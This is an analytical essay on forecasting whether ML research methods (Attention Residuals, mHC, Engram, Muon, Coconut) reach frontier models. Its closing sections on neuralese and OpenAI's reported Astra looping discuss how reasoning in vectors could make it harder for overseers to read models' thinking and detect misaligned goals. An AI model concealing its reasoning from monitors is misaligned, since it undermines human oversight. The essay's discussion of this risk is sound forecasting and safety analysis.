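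The team's fitted curves also show that such results do little to establish the gain at frontier scale. The 1.25-fold advantage applies at about $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. At $10^{25}$, the same curves imply an advantage of about 1.5-fold. But the two exponents, 0.057 and 0.058, differ only in the last digit reported, and if they were equal, the advantage would be about 1.2-fold.

In Tencent's tests, Attention Residuals scored more than six points below the baseline at both model sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, its loss was 13% higher than the baseline's, so the model was worse overall. A forecaster who relied on this result would have concluded that Moonshot's gains didn't transfer.

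Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Attention Residuals and a second new design. Su (2026), who is outside the company, analysed the method's learned vectors in K3 in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* and counted 186 in active use, two for each of the model's 93 layers.

K3 uses Attention Residuals, but that doesn't show how much they help it. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot claimed that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. It credited several changes together, including better data. Moonshot also invented the method, so its decision to use it isn't independent confirmation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) is somewhat better evidence that the method transfers, because it describes another large model that uses the block version.

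### How a method can fail unfairly

Zhao and colleagues write that they checked their code line by line against the original paper and that a coding error doesn't explain the result. Yet the formula they give differs from the original in at least two ways:

1. They start each $w_l$ at small random values. The Kimi team says these vectors must start at zero, which gives every earlier output the same weight at first and prevents unstable training.
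2. They divide each score $w_l \cdot k_i$ by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The original formula has no such division.

The random start probably didn't cause the poor result. With $d = 2048$, the division shrinks the random starting scores to about 0.02, so the weights begin almost equal anyway. The division itself may have done more harm. It makes every score 45 times smaller for the same $w_l$, so the model could have stayed close to a plain average of earlier layers for much of its training. This is a guess, which someone could check by repeating the test without the division.

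The shared training settings could also make a useful method appear to fail. Researchers have spent years finding settings that suit the standard Transformer, and a modified model may need different ones. LayerScale, which also did worse than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, is a likely example. It multiplies each layer's output by a learned number that starts at 0.0001, so the layers contribute almost nothing at first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that under their fixed settings these layers may have trained too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens.

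They had a good reason not to tune each method separately, because a method could then win just by getting more tuning than the baseline. A fixed recipe shows whether a method helps when nothing else changes. But a frontier developer can adjust everything around a method, so forecasters usually need to know whether it helps after those adjustments. The fixed recipe probably doesn't fully explain the result for Attention Residuals, though. In its five-size comparison, the Kimi team also used settings chosen for the baseline, and its method still won.

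Two other groups have tested the method. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that it helped models with 220 million and 533 million parameters but harmed those with 1.04 billion and 7.6 billion. A 28-layer model with 508 million parameters also did slightly worse than its baseline. Overall, the gain seems to disappear with scale, but Luo and colleagues worked from the paper's description and tested a different version of the method. Theirs averages the running totals after each layer or block, while the original averages separate outputs. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) also interprets the original formula as using separate outputs. Running totals from neighbouring layers are nearly identical, so changing the weights makes little difference to the average. One of the fixes Luo and colleagues propose, using each layer's own output, was already part of the original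 method.

Their training runs were also very short. The model with 7.6 billion parameters was trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly one for every six parameters. The Kimi team's model with 528 million active parameters was trained on 119 billion tokens, or more than 200 for every active parameter.

Su kept the separate outputs and started the vectors at zero. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the block version reached an average loss of 2.973 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 2.997 for the ordinary design. The model was dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so the method doesn't need the Kimi team's sparser design to work. At 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, Su compared the method only with a modified version of it, so those runs don't show whether it still beats the ordinary design.

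| Test | Parameters | Change from the original method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Residuals* | 194 million to 3 billion active | None | Better at every size |
| Su | 0.5 billion | None in the basic formula | Better |
| Luo and colleagues | 220 and 533 million | Averages running totals | Better |
| Luo and colleagues | 508 million (28 layers) | Averages running totals | Slightly worse |
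| Luo and colleagues | 1.04 and 7.6 billion | Averages running totals | Worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 and 3 billion | Random start, scores divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | Worse |

Every failure in the table comes from a version of the method that differs from the published one. All the failures except the slight one also occurred in models with at least a billion parameters. None of these outside tests compared the published version with an ordinary model at that size, so scale could still be part of the explanation, although Moonshot's own results at 3 billion active parameters count against that.

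The Tencent result for hyper-connections is even harder to interpret. The full method carries information past the layers in several parallel streams and mixes the streams before and after each layer. Zhao and colleagues left out the mixing before each layer because their code didn't support it. In the Kimi team's tests, a later version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.747.

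Zhao and colleagues also say that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections, and suggest that the benefit may appear only at that scale. But *Attention Residuals* cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model with standard residual connections, the ordinary running total. Forecasters shouldn't count DeepSeek-V3 as a success for hyper-connections based on the Tencent paper. That paper is also unreliable about Llama 3, which it describes as using SwiGLU in one place and GeGLU in another.

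The retest still has some value despite these problems. The Tencent and Kimi teams both tested DenseFormer, which also combines earlier layers' outputs but with fixed weights, and neither found a benefit.

### What success rate a forecaster can use

The two retests support almost any rate from 5% to 58%, depending on what counts as success:

| Retest | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
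| 2021 | Lower final loss | 15 of 51 (29%) |
| 2021 | Lower final loss without extra parameters | 7 of 51 (14%) |
| 2026 | Apparent gain at 1.2 billion parameters | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 2026 | Gain that survives correction | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| 2026 | Gain that survives correction, and trains at 3 billion | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| 2026 | Better than the single baseline at 3 billion | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The last figure is too high to use because Zhao and colleagues picked seven of those 12 changes for their good results at the smaller size. The 5% figure probably underestimates the share of methods with some real benefit, since the test missed small gains and may have failed good methods unfairly.

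None of these rates comes from a random sample. Zhao and colleagues chose methods to cover different parts of the Transformer, and required each to have a published test on a model with at least half a billion parameters. Many preprints have no such test, so the typical preprint may do worse. The 19 changes also aren't independent, since four include QK-Norm. Even if they were independent random draws, the 95% interval around 2 of 19 would run from about 3% to 31%.

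The choice of rate hardly matters for a single preprint. In the running example, a 5% probability of transfer would raise the forecast from 20% to 20.2%, and a 32% probability would raise it to 21.3%. The 30% used so far is near the top of the plausible range, and 10% to 30% seems reasonable for a method that nobody else has tested. The rate matters much more when estimating how many of a year's preprints will reach large systems. With a hundred similar preprints and the other factors unchanged, 5% implies one adoption and 32% implies about six.

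If someone has retested the method, the quality of that test matters more than the average rate. Suppose a retest fails 95% of useless methods but also 40% of good ones. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and lowers the probability that the method is good from 30% to 15%. If the testers changed the method so much that 80% of good methods would fail, the ratio is 0.84 and the probability falls only to 27%. In the case of Attention Residuals, a forecaster could have noticed the problem by comparing two formulas, without training any models.

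## From a tested method to a working system

A method can pass every retest and still never be used in a large model. A retest measures whether the method improves a number, such as loss or benchmark accuracy, in a fairly short training run. A developer who wants to sell access to a model also needs the training run to stay stable for trillions of tokens. The method has to suit the available chips and work with every other component of the model, without using so much time or memory that its benefit disappears. After release, the system has to answer users quickly and reliably.

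Engineers in other fields measure this kind of progress with technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s to judge how close a technology was to use in space. The current scale runs from level 1, where researchers have only observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the technology has worked on a real mission. A component that works in the laboratory is at level 4, and a prototype that works in realistic conditions is at level 6.

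Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Their levels run from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment), with a review before a project moves up. The levels cover data as well as code, because a model that works on tidy research data may fail on what users type. A project can drop back to an earlier level if a problem appears.

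Neither scale gives the probability that a method will reach the next level. But on NASA's scale, a preprint with careful tests on small models is at about level 4, however large its reported gain. A forecaster can then check which of the later tests the method has passed.

### Two methods in two weeks

Two methods from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provide a natural comparison. DeepSeek published manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) on 31 December 2025 and a memory module called Engram on 12 January 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an author of both papers. Each team tested its method in 27-billion-parameter models and reported better scores on reasoning benchmarks. Many commentators expected both methods in DeepSeek-V4, the company's next large model. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 with mHC but without Engram.

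mHC changes how information passes between layers. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the ordinary Transformer's single running total with several, called streams, and mix them at every layer. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, then

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $F_l$ is the layer itself. $A_l$ combines the streams into the layer's input, $C_l$ distributes its output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three.

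The trouble comes from multiplying by a new $B_l$ at every layer. If each layer made a signal just 14% stronger, 60 layers would make it about 2,600 times stronger. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that plain hyper-connections amplified signals by up to 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000. (A reduced version of plain hyper-connections also failed in Tencent's retest.)

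mHC requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. For example, with two streams, $B_l$ might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the streams hold the values 10 and 2, mixing changes them to 7.6 and 4.4, but their total stays 12. Multiplying two of these mixing matrices gives another of the same kind, so signals can't build up over many layers. DeepSeek only approximates this condition, by alternately rescaling the columns and rows 20 times, but that reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6.

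The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary design. Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and found that the advantage shrank only slightly as training compute grew. They trained another 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens to test the method in a longer run.

Engram gives the model a table in which it can look up common phrases. Without one, a Transformer may need several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. Engram takes the last two or three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn them into row numbers in very large tables of learned vectors. The model then decides how much of the retrieved information to use. Leaving out a small smoothing step, the calculation is

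$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's current vector for the token, $d$ is its length, and $k$ and $v$ are two learned transformations of the retrieved vectors. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved phrase doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the phrase has little effect on the model.

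In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small networks, or experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. They removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for Engram's 5.7-billion-parameter table, so the model's size and amount of computation stayed the same. After training on 262 billion tokens, the model scored 55.9 on the BBH benchmark, compared with 50.9 without Engram.

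The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is much more plentiful than GPU memory. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a 100-billion-parameter table, which slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. But they used models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and no experts, which are much simpler to run than a frontier model.

### The engineering behind mHC

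mHC requires little extra arithmetic, but GPUs often spend more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them. Suppose one stream has a width of $C$ numbers. By Xie and colleagues' count, an ordinary running total moves about $3C$ numbers per token at each layer. Hyper-connections with four streams move about $34C$, or eleven times as many, unless engineers find a way to reduce this.

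DeepSeek's engineers wrote GPU programs that combine several steps, so the chip fetches the same numbers less often. They saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. They also changed when GPUs exchange data, so that the chips could keep calculating during the exchange. After these changes, mHC with four streams added 6.7% to training time.

According to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek also wanted its training runs to be exactly repeatable, which makes faults easier to trace. The usual fast method for one small matrix multiplication in mHC can give slightly different answers each time, so the engineers had to write another implementation.

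V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, almost 60 times as many as the largest model in the mHC paper. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The V4 runs still had sudden jumps in loss, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Capping some of the values helped, as did temporarily using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters to choose experts, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work. A forecaster who had read only the mHC paper would have had little reason to expect this particular problem.

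### What people predicted

In January, World Journal's *DeepSeek或引入新記憶架構 梁文鋒：當前主流大型模型效率差* reported that several observers thought Engram was very likely to be a core technology of V4. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *DeepSeek tiết lộ kỹ thuật mới để vượt giới hạn GPU* reported more cautiously that V4 might be the first model to use Engram on a large scale.

The software company Kilo Code was much more confident. In late February, its *DeepSeek V4*, which aimed to separate rumours from facts, listed Engram as the first of three "technical truths" about the model, with the words "Verdict: TRUE". Its reason was that DeepSeek "did not just leak this; they published the paper". But the paper showed only that DeepSeek had developed and tested Engram, not that V4 would contain it.

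Kilo Code was right about V4's million-token context window and also expected mHC. But the V4 report mentions Engram only at the end, citing the paper by Cheng and colleagues as an example of what DeepSeek will explore in future. If "TRUE" meant a probability of 95%, the Engram forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

DeepSeek left Engram out of V4 but included it in V4.1-Flash. In late July, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash, and NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 flash 0731* lists mHC but not Engram in that model's architecture. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has sections on Engram and a revised form of mHC. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the model has 552 billion parameters in its main part and 196 billion more in Engram.

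In their small models, Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they gave Engram 20% to 25% of the parameters that the model doesn't use for a given token. The share in V4.1-Flash is about 27%, so their finding seems to have remained useful at a much larger scale. Other details changed, including the maximum phrase length. They found that looking up four-token phrases was slightly worse than stopping at three, but suggested that larger tables might reverse this. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model's October update, describes phrases of up to four tokens.

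DeepSeek adopted Engram eight months after publication, so forecasters who expected it in V4 were wrong, but those who expected it in a DeepSeek model by the end of 2026 were right.

Even people checking the outcome could miss that Engram had shipped in a later model. The software company memU had also predicted that V4 would ship with Engram. In a later correction, memU's *DeepSeek V4 Engram Memory* (2026) said that V4's official documents don't mention Engram and that the module "may yet appear in a later model". Yet the same correction mentions V4.1-Flash and its October update, both of which already used Engram.

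### From a blog post to a trillion parameters

V4 also used Muon, an optimizer that began outside any frontier company. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. A few directions usually dominate the proposed change to a matrix, and Muon makes all directions about equally strong.

Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a simple approximation. If $s$ is the strength of one direction, each repetition replaces it with

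$$a s + b s^3 + c s^5$$

DeepSeek uses ten repetitions. The first eight use $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, which quickly bring weak directions close to full strength. The last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle each strength at 1. In those two repetitions, a direction with strength 0.70 goes to 0.97 and then 1.00.

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in an informal contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. He and his colleagues then described it in a blog post. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, tested it at a larger scale in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* and used it to train its Kimi K2 model a few months later.

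| Date | Step | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jordan sets a training-speed record with Muon | 124 million parameters |
| December 2024 | Jordan and colleagues publish the blog post | 1.5 billion |
| February 2025 | Moonshot publishes its scaling tests | 16 billion |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 | 1 trillion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 | 1.6 trillion |

Muon went from the blog post to a trillion-parameter model in seven months. A forecaster who waited for peer review would have missed most of that progress, but one who followed the contest could have seen other people reproduce the gain long before Moonshot used it.

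Using Muon in larger models required changes. Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and rescaled Muon's updates so that existing AdamW settings would still work. Kimi K2 also needed a way to keep attention scores from growing too large. DeepSeek didn't need that fix, because V4's attention design already rescales the vectors it compares. But DeepSeek had to redesign how it divided work among GPUs, because Muon needs a whole matrix at once and developers normally split matrices across GPUs to save memory. It also kept AdamW for some parts of the model, including several of mHC's parameters.

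Muon's adoption didn't require a large speedup. Muon was among the optimizers in the retest where the best speedups fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and Moonshot had already released Kimi K2, which was trained with Muon, before the retest appeared.

### What a forecaster could have noticed

Some of the signs that impressed commentators couldn't distinguish mHC from Engram. Liang's name was on both papers, both reported gains at 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had published both shortly before a major release. Other signs did favour mHC:

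- **Large-scale use.** Xie and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's own large-scale training runs supported their findings, and gave the cost as 6.7% of training time. Cheng and colleagues made no similar claim for Engram.
- **Use in other experiments.** Cheng and colleagues trained their models with mHC and Muon, including the ones without Engram. DeepSeek's researchers were apparently already treating those two methods as standard and Engram as the thing to test. (DeepSeek revised the Engram paper in July 2026, so a forecaster would have had to find this in the January version.)
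- **Length of training.** mHC had been through a trillion-token run, though only in a small model. The main Engram models saw 262 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of V4-Pro's total.
- **Changes to how the model runs.** Engram works best if the software that serves users can fetch rows from ordinary memory in time. Cheng and colleagues had tried this only on a simple prototype.

I think the first of these was the strongest, because it came closest to direct evidence that the method worked in the kind of run V4 would need. Timing probably mattered too. Training on 33 trillion tokens takes a long time, so DeepSeek may have settled V4's design before the Engram experiments finished.

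These explanations are easy to find once the result is known. Suppose someone compares the two methods on ten irrelevant signs, each of which has a 50% chance of applying to either method. The chance that a given sign applies to the adopted method and not to the deferred one is 25%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

If DeepSeek had used Engram and deferred mHC, commentators could have explained that just as well. Engram eases the shortage of GPU memory, a serious problem for a Chinese company, while mHC moves much more data and comes from a design known to be unstable. Muon fits the list above, since Moonshot tested it in a large run before using it in a larger one, but it is in this comparison because it succeeded. To test the signs properly, a forecaster would have to write them down in advance and apply them to many methods, including ones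 that developers dropped.

### Useful, but how useful?

A developer's decision to adopt a method is good evidence that it expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. mHC increased training time by 6.7%. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by that much in about two weeks, so DeepSeek presumably expected a benefit at least as large as two weeks of compute growth. The benefit could be much larger, but we can't tell from the decision to use mHC.

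V4's scores don't settle the matter either. Before the final stages of training, V4-Pro scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters, a new attention design, a new optimizer and better data. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, it did worse than V3.2, scoring 59.2 against 63.9. DeepSeek describes V4's architecture as relatively complex because, to reduce risk, it kept many components that had worked in early tests. It plans to find out which are essential.

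Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, did this for mHC in smaller models. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model and averaged the scores on five benchmarks:

| Design | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary running total | 52.4 |
| Plain hyper-connections | 55.8 |
| mHC | 55.0 |
| Several streams with no mixing | 55.4 |

The last three scores are too close to rank confidently. Another group therefore reproduced the benefit of having several streams, but found that mHC's constrained mixing did no better than leaving the streams unmixed. mHC also increased training time by 7% to 27% in these tests, more than DeepSeek had reported. Tencent had already adopted the version without mixing in its Hy4 preview model.

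Xie and colleagues added the parts of plain hyper-connections one at a time, starting with mixing, which accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in loss. This gave them good reason to think that mixing mattered. But Zhang and colleagues found that learned reading and writing of the streams (done by $A_l$ and $C_l$) works about as well without mixing as unconstrained mixing does on its own, so whichever part Xie and colleagues had added first would probably have accounted for most of the improvement.

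Engram's contribution to V4.1-Flash is just as hard to determine. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This shows that the model had stored many of its facts in the table, but a model trained without Engram would have stored many of the same facts elsewhere. DeepSeek (2026) attributes V4.1-Flash's benchmark results to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks.

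## A forecast that relied on an unscaled method

In December 2024, researchers at Meta described a method for language models to reason without writing out their thoughts. Four months later, the AI 2027 scenario depicted a fictional company using a version of it in a 2027 system, although nobody was then known to have used the method in a large model. The scenario's team dated the necessary progress to April 2027. That date is still in the future, but newer evidence is already relevant to the team's reasoning.

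### How Coconut works

Language models solve hard problems better if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. For each token the model writes, its last layer produces a long vector (a list of numbers), which the model uses to pick that token. Most of the information in the vector is lost when the model reduces it to a single token.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, let the model skip the token. They called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". If $h_t$ is the last layer's vector, $x_{t+1}$ the token the model would pick from it, and $e(x_{t+1})$ the vector that represents this token at the input, then

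$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when the model writes} \\ h_t & \text{when it reasons in vectors} \end{cases}$$

After a fixed number of vector steps, the model goes back to writing and gives its answer.

A written step commits the model to one line of reasoning, while a vector can represent several at once. In one logic puzzle, Hao and colleagues made the model write after a single vector step, and its most likely next move had a probability of 0.33. After two vector steps, it gave 0.87 to a move on a different branch, so it had apparently still been representing more than one branch after the first step.

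Nobody has a collection of good vector thoughts to train on, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions. They replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. At each stage, they trained the model to predict the remaining text.

All the experiments used GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems, and the other two tests are artificial logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

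| Training | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Vectors, but no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut beat written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but so did models trained in the same stages without vectors. Those wins therefore came mostly from the staged training. The vectors made a clear difference only on GSM8k, where Coconut used a third as many tokens as written reasoning but scored almost nine points lower. Even there, an earlier method that uses no vectors and removes written steps more gradually had scored 30.0%.

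*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests a reason for this split. Picking a token commits a model to one path. This risks an early mistake but allows precise computation, which arithmetic needs because its intermediate results must be exact.

The "no stages" row matters most for a forecast because, without written solutions to guide it, the model did no better than one that answered immediately. Training was also slow, because a solution with $n$ vector steps needs $n+1$ sequential passes through the model. Hao and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it hard to use many processors at once.

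### From GPT-2 to a 2027 system

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. In the story, its models come to reason in vectors, which the team calls "neuralese" because people can't easily read them. The argument for expecting this goes roughly as follows:

1. Written reasoning is a bottleneck. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits of information, while a model's internal vectors contain thousands of numbers. Passing on the vectors could transmit over 1,000 times as much.
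2. As far as the team knew, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not put the idea into their frontier models.
3. The team guessed that the gain was too small to justify the cost of training. An ordinary model can learn to predict every word of "This is an example" at the same time, because the training text supplies the earlier words. A model that reasons in vectors has to compute each vector before it can start on the next.
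4. By April 2027, research will have lowered this cost and raised the gain.

The 1,000-fold figure overstates a real bottleneck. A Transformer's attention already gives it access to vectors it computed for earlier tokens, though it can send information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing a token. A wider channel also helps only if the model learns to use it, and Coconut's modest results on GSM8k suggest that this is difficult.

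Coconut supports the guess about cost, since Hao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. It provides almost no support for the April 2027 date, which depends on how fast the method will improve, because one paper on one small model can't show that. The date therefore depended on the team's judgement, and Kokotajlo concedes in *AI 2027* that "much of this is guesswork". The team's explanation mentions only cost and performance, but a company that adopts the method will also find it harder to read its models' reasoning, and so to notice when they misbehave.

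The scenario depended only partly on Coconut. The team named substitutes that would serve the story about as well, such as models that reason in an efficient artificial language. It also accepted that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice and the story more optimistic. The method therefore mattered more to the forecast of whether anyone could monitor AI than to the forecast of what AI could do.

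According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because he still considered that the single most likely year.

### Would the laboratories already have used it?

An obvious objection to the team's explanation is that if reasoning in vectors worked, some frontier company would have paid the extra training cost. These companies have plenty of money and talented researchers, and many of the tasks their models still failed in 2025 seemed to need long trains of thought. They all still relied on written reasoning, which suggests that nobody knew how to make reasoning in vectors work, and that it might take a breakthrough as large as the Transformer.

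As with any unadopted method, the strength of this argument depends on how many companies had seriously tried vector reasoning. One reply is that a method can become worth using without improving. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* reports that companies once used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for later training, and that xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts. Vector reasoning is at its greatest disadvantage in pretraining, where ordinary models process all the words of a text in parallel. In later training, a model usually gets one score for a whole answer, so the disadvantage is much smaller.

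Suppose reasoning in vectors makes pretraining five times as expensive and doesn't affect the later phase. The total cost of training rises almost fivefold if a company spends 100 times as much on pretraining as on the later phase, and threefold if it spends the same amount on each. Even a threefold increase is large, but the company could avoid most of it by pretraining an ordinary model and converting it afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did.

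*13 Arguments* lists six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against. One argument for it is that researchers had published at least ten papers in the past year on recurrent language models, which feed their internal vectors back into themselves. One argument against it is that no version works at scale despite this effort.

These two arguments describe much the same body of research. Small experiments take few resources, and researchers would probably publish many of them whether the method was about to succeed or was a dead end, so the number of papers is weak evidence either way. Successful tests on steadily larger models would be much stronger evidence. Public tests of Coconut have moved to larger models only slowly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on models with up to 4 billion parameters, 14 months after the original paper. That study examined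 how the vector steps affect one another, not how far the method scales, but Muon had reached a trillion-parameter model in half that time.

Several other arguments against a transition concern training. Companies have an enormous amount of human text that models can use to learn to reason in words, but no comparable data for reasoning in vectors. Deeper computation also takes longer for each batch of text, so a training run of fixed length gets through fewer batches. Readable reasoning has commercial value too, because customers and developers use it to find out what went wrong.

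The list ends without a confident conclusion. It cites two prediction markets, one at 47% for early transformative AI systems primarily using text and the other at 91% for Transformers still being the best language models by 2026, and favours Transformers slightly more than either market does. The two markets cover different questions, since a Transformer that feeds vectors back into itself could still count as a Transformer while doing much of its reasoning outside text.

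### The Metaculus question

The Metaculus question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) opened on 12 June 2025. On 11 August, its 13 forecasters had a median release date of 19 June 2027, with a 25% chance of a release by 18 September 2026 and a 10% chance of none before 2030. The median was 26 June 2027 in mid-September, 26 September 2027 by 12 October, and 1 December 2027 on 15 November, when there were 49 forecasters.

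The expected date moved 165 days later over a period of 96 days, so the expected wait for neuralese was longer in November than in August. The number of forecasters had almost quadrupled, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical. The shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

In August 2026, *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* still listed neuralese. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique in Astra that improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking.

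The technique is recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before it outputs a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates it with a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Each token then gets eight layers of processing with the parameters of only four.

Recurrent depth repeats the computation on a single token and then outputs a token as usual, whereas Coconut passes a vector from one step to the next in place of a token. A model with recurrent depth can therefore still process all the words of a training text in parallel, which avoids the main problem that the AI 2027 team had described. OpenAI seems to have avoided this problem by using a different method, without solving it for Coconut.

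The evidence that Astra works this way is good but indirect. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it*, notes that the original report relied on one anonymous source and that OpenAI's Pachocki did not deny it, saying only that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is close to confirmation, because limiting the use of looping implies that OpenAI uses it.

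More support came in October, when Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treated it as a fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each written token. A month earlier, Raschka (2026) had still written of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The October article also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired had worried about models gaining a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. For a forecaster, the reason for the dismissals matters less than that people with inside knowledge took the problem seriously.

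Outsiders know much less about how much looping helps. Astra is better than its predecessor at most things, but OpenAI presumably changed many parts of it at once. Public experiments offer few clues:

- Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes tests on finished models with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters, in which no setting raised accuracy beyond noise. It cites earlier work where the same trick gained 2.6 percentage points in a 4-billion-parameter model and at most 1.1 in one with 30 billion. But these tests added loops without any retraining, while OpenAI could train Astra to use them. Digisensus is also a small company reporting its own experiment.
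- Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports on BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters that reasons in vectors. It solved almost 30% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost. This is a promising result for efficiency, but the o3 preview had solved 76% of these puzzles in December 2024, so it says little about the frontier.

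Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons not to have a model loop thousands of times and stop writing altogether. Every extra loop uses computing power, so a model with a fixed budget can write fewer tokens, and at some point those tokens are worth more than another loop. The more fundamental reason is that models learn to reason from human writing, and there is no human record of reasoning in vectors for them to learn from. Hao and colleagues had found the same difficulty in GPT-2 when they removed the written solutions. Someone who read that result in April 2025 had reason to doubt that lower training costs would be enough.

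The limits might not last. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique, and a warning from Buck Shlegeris that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of looping. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. The precedent is also a reason to raise the probability of deeper looping, because a company that has built and sold one looped model has solved many of the engineering problems in building the next.

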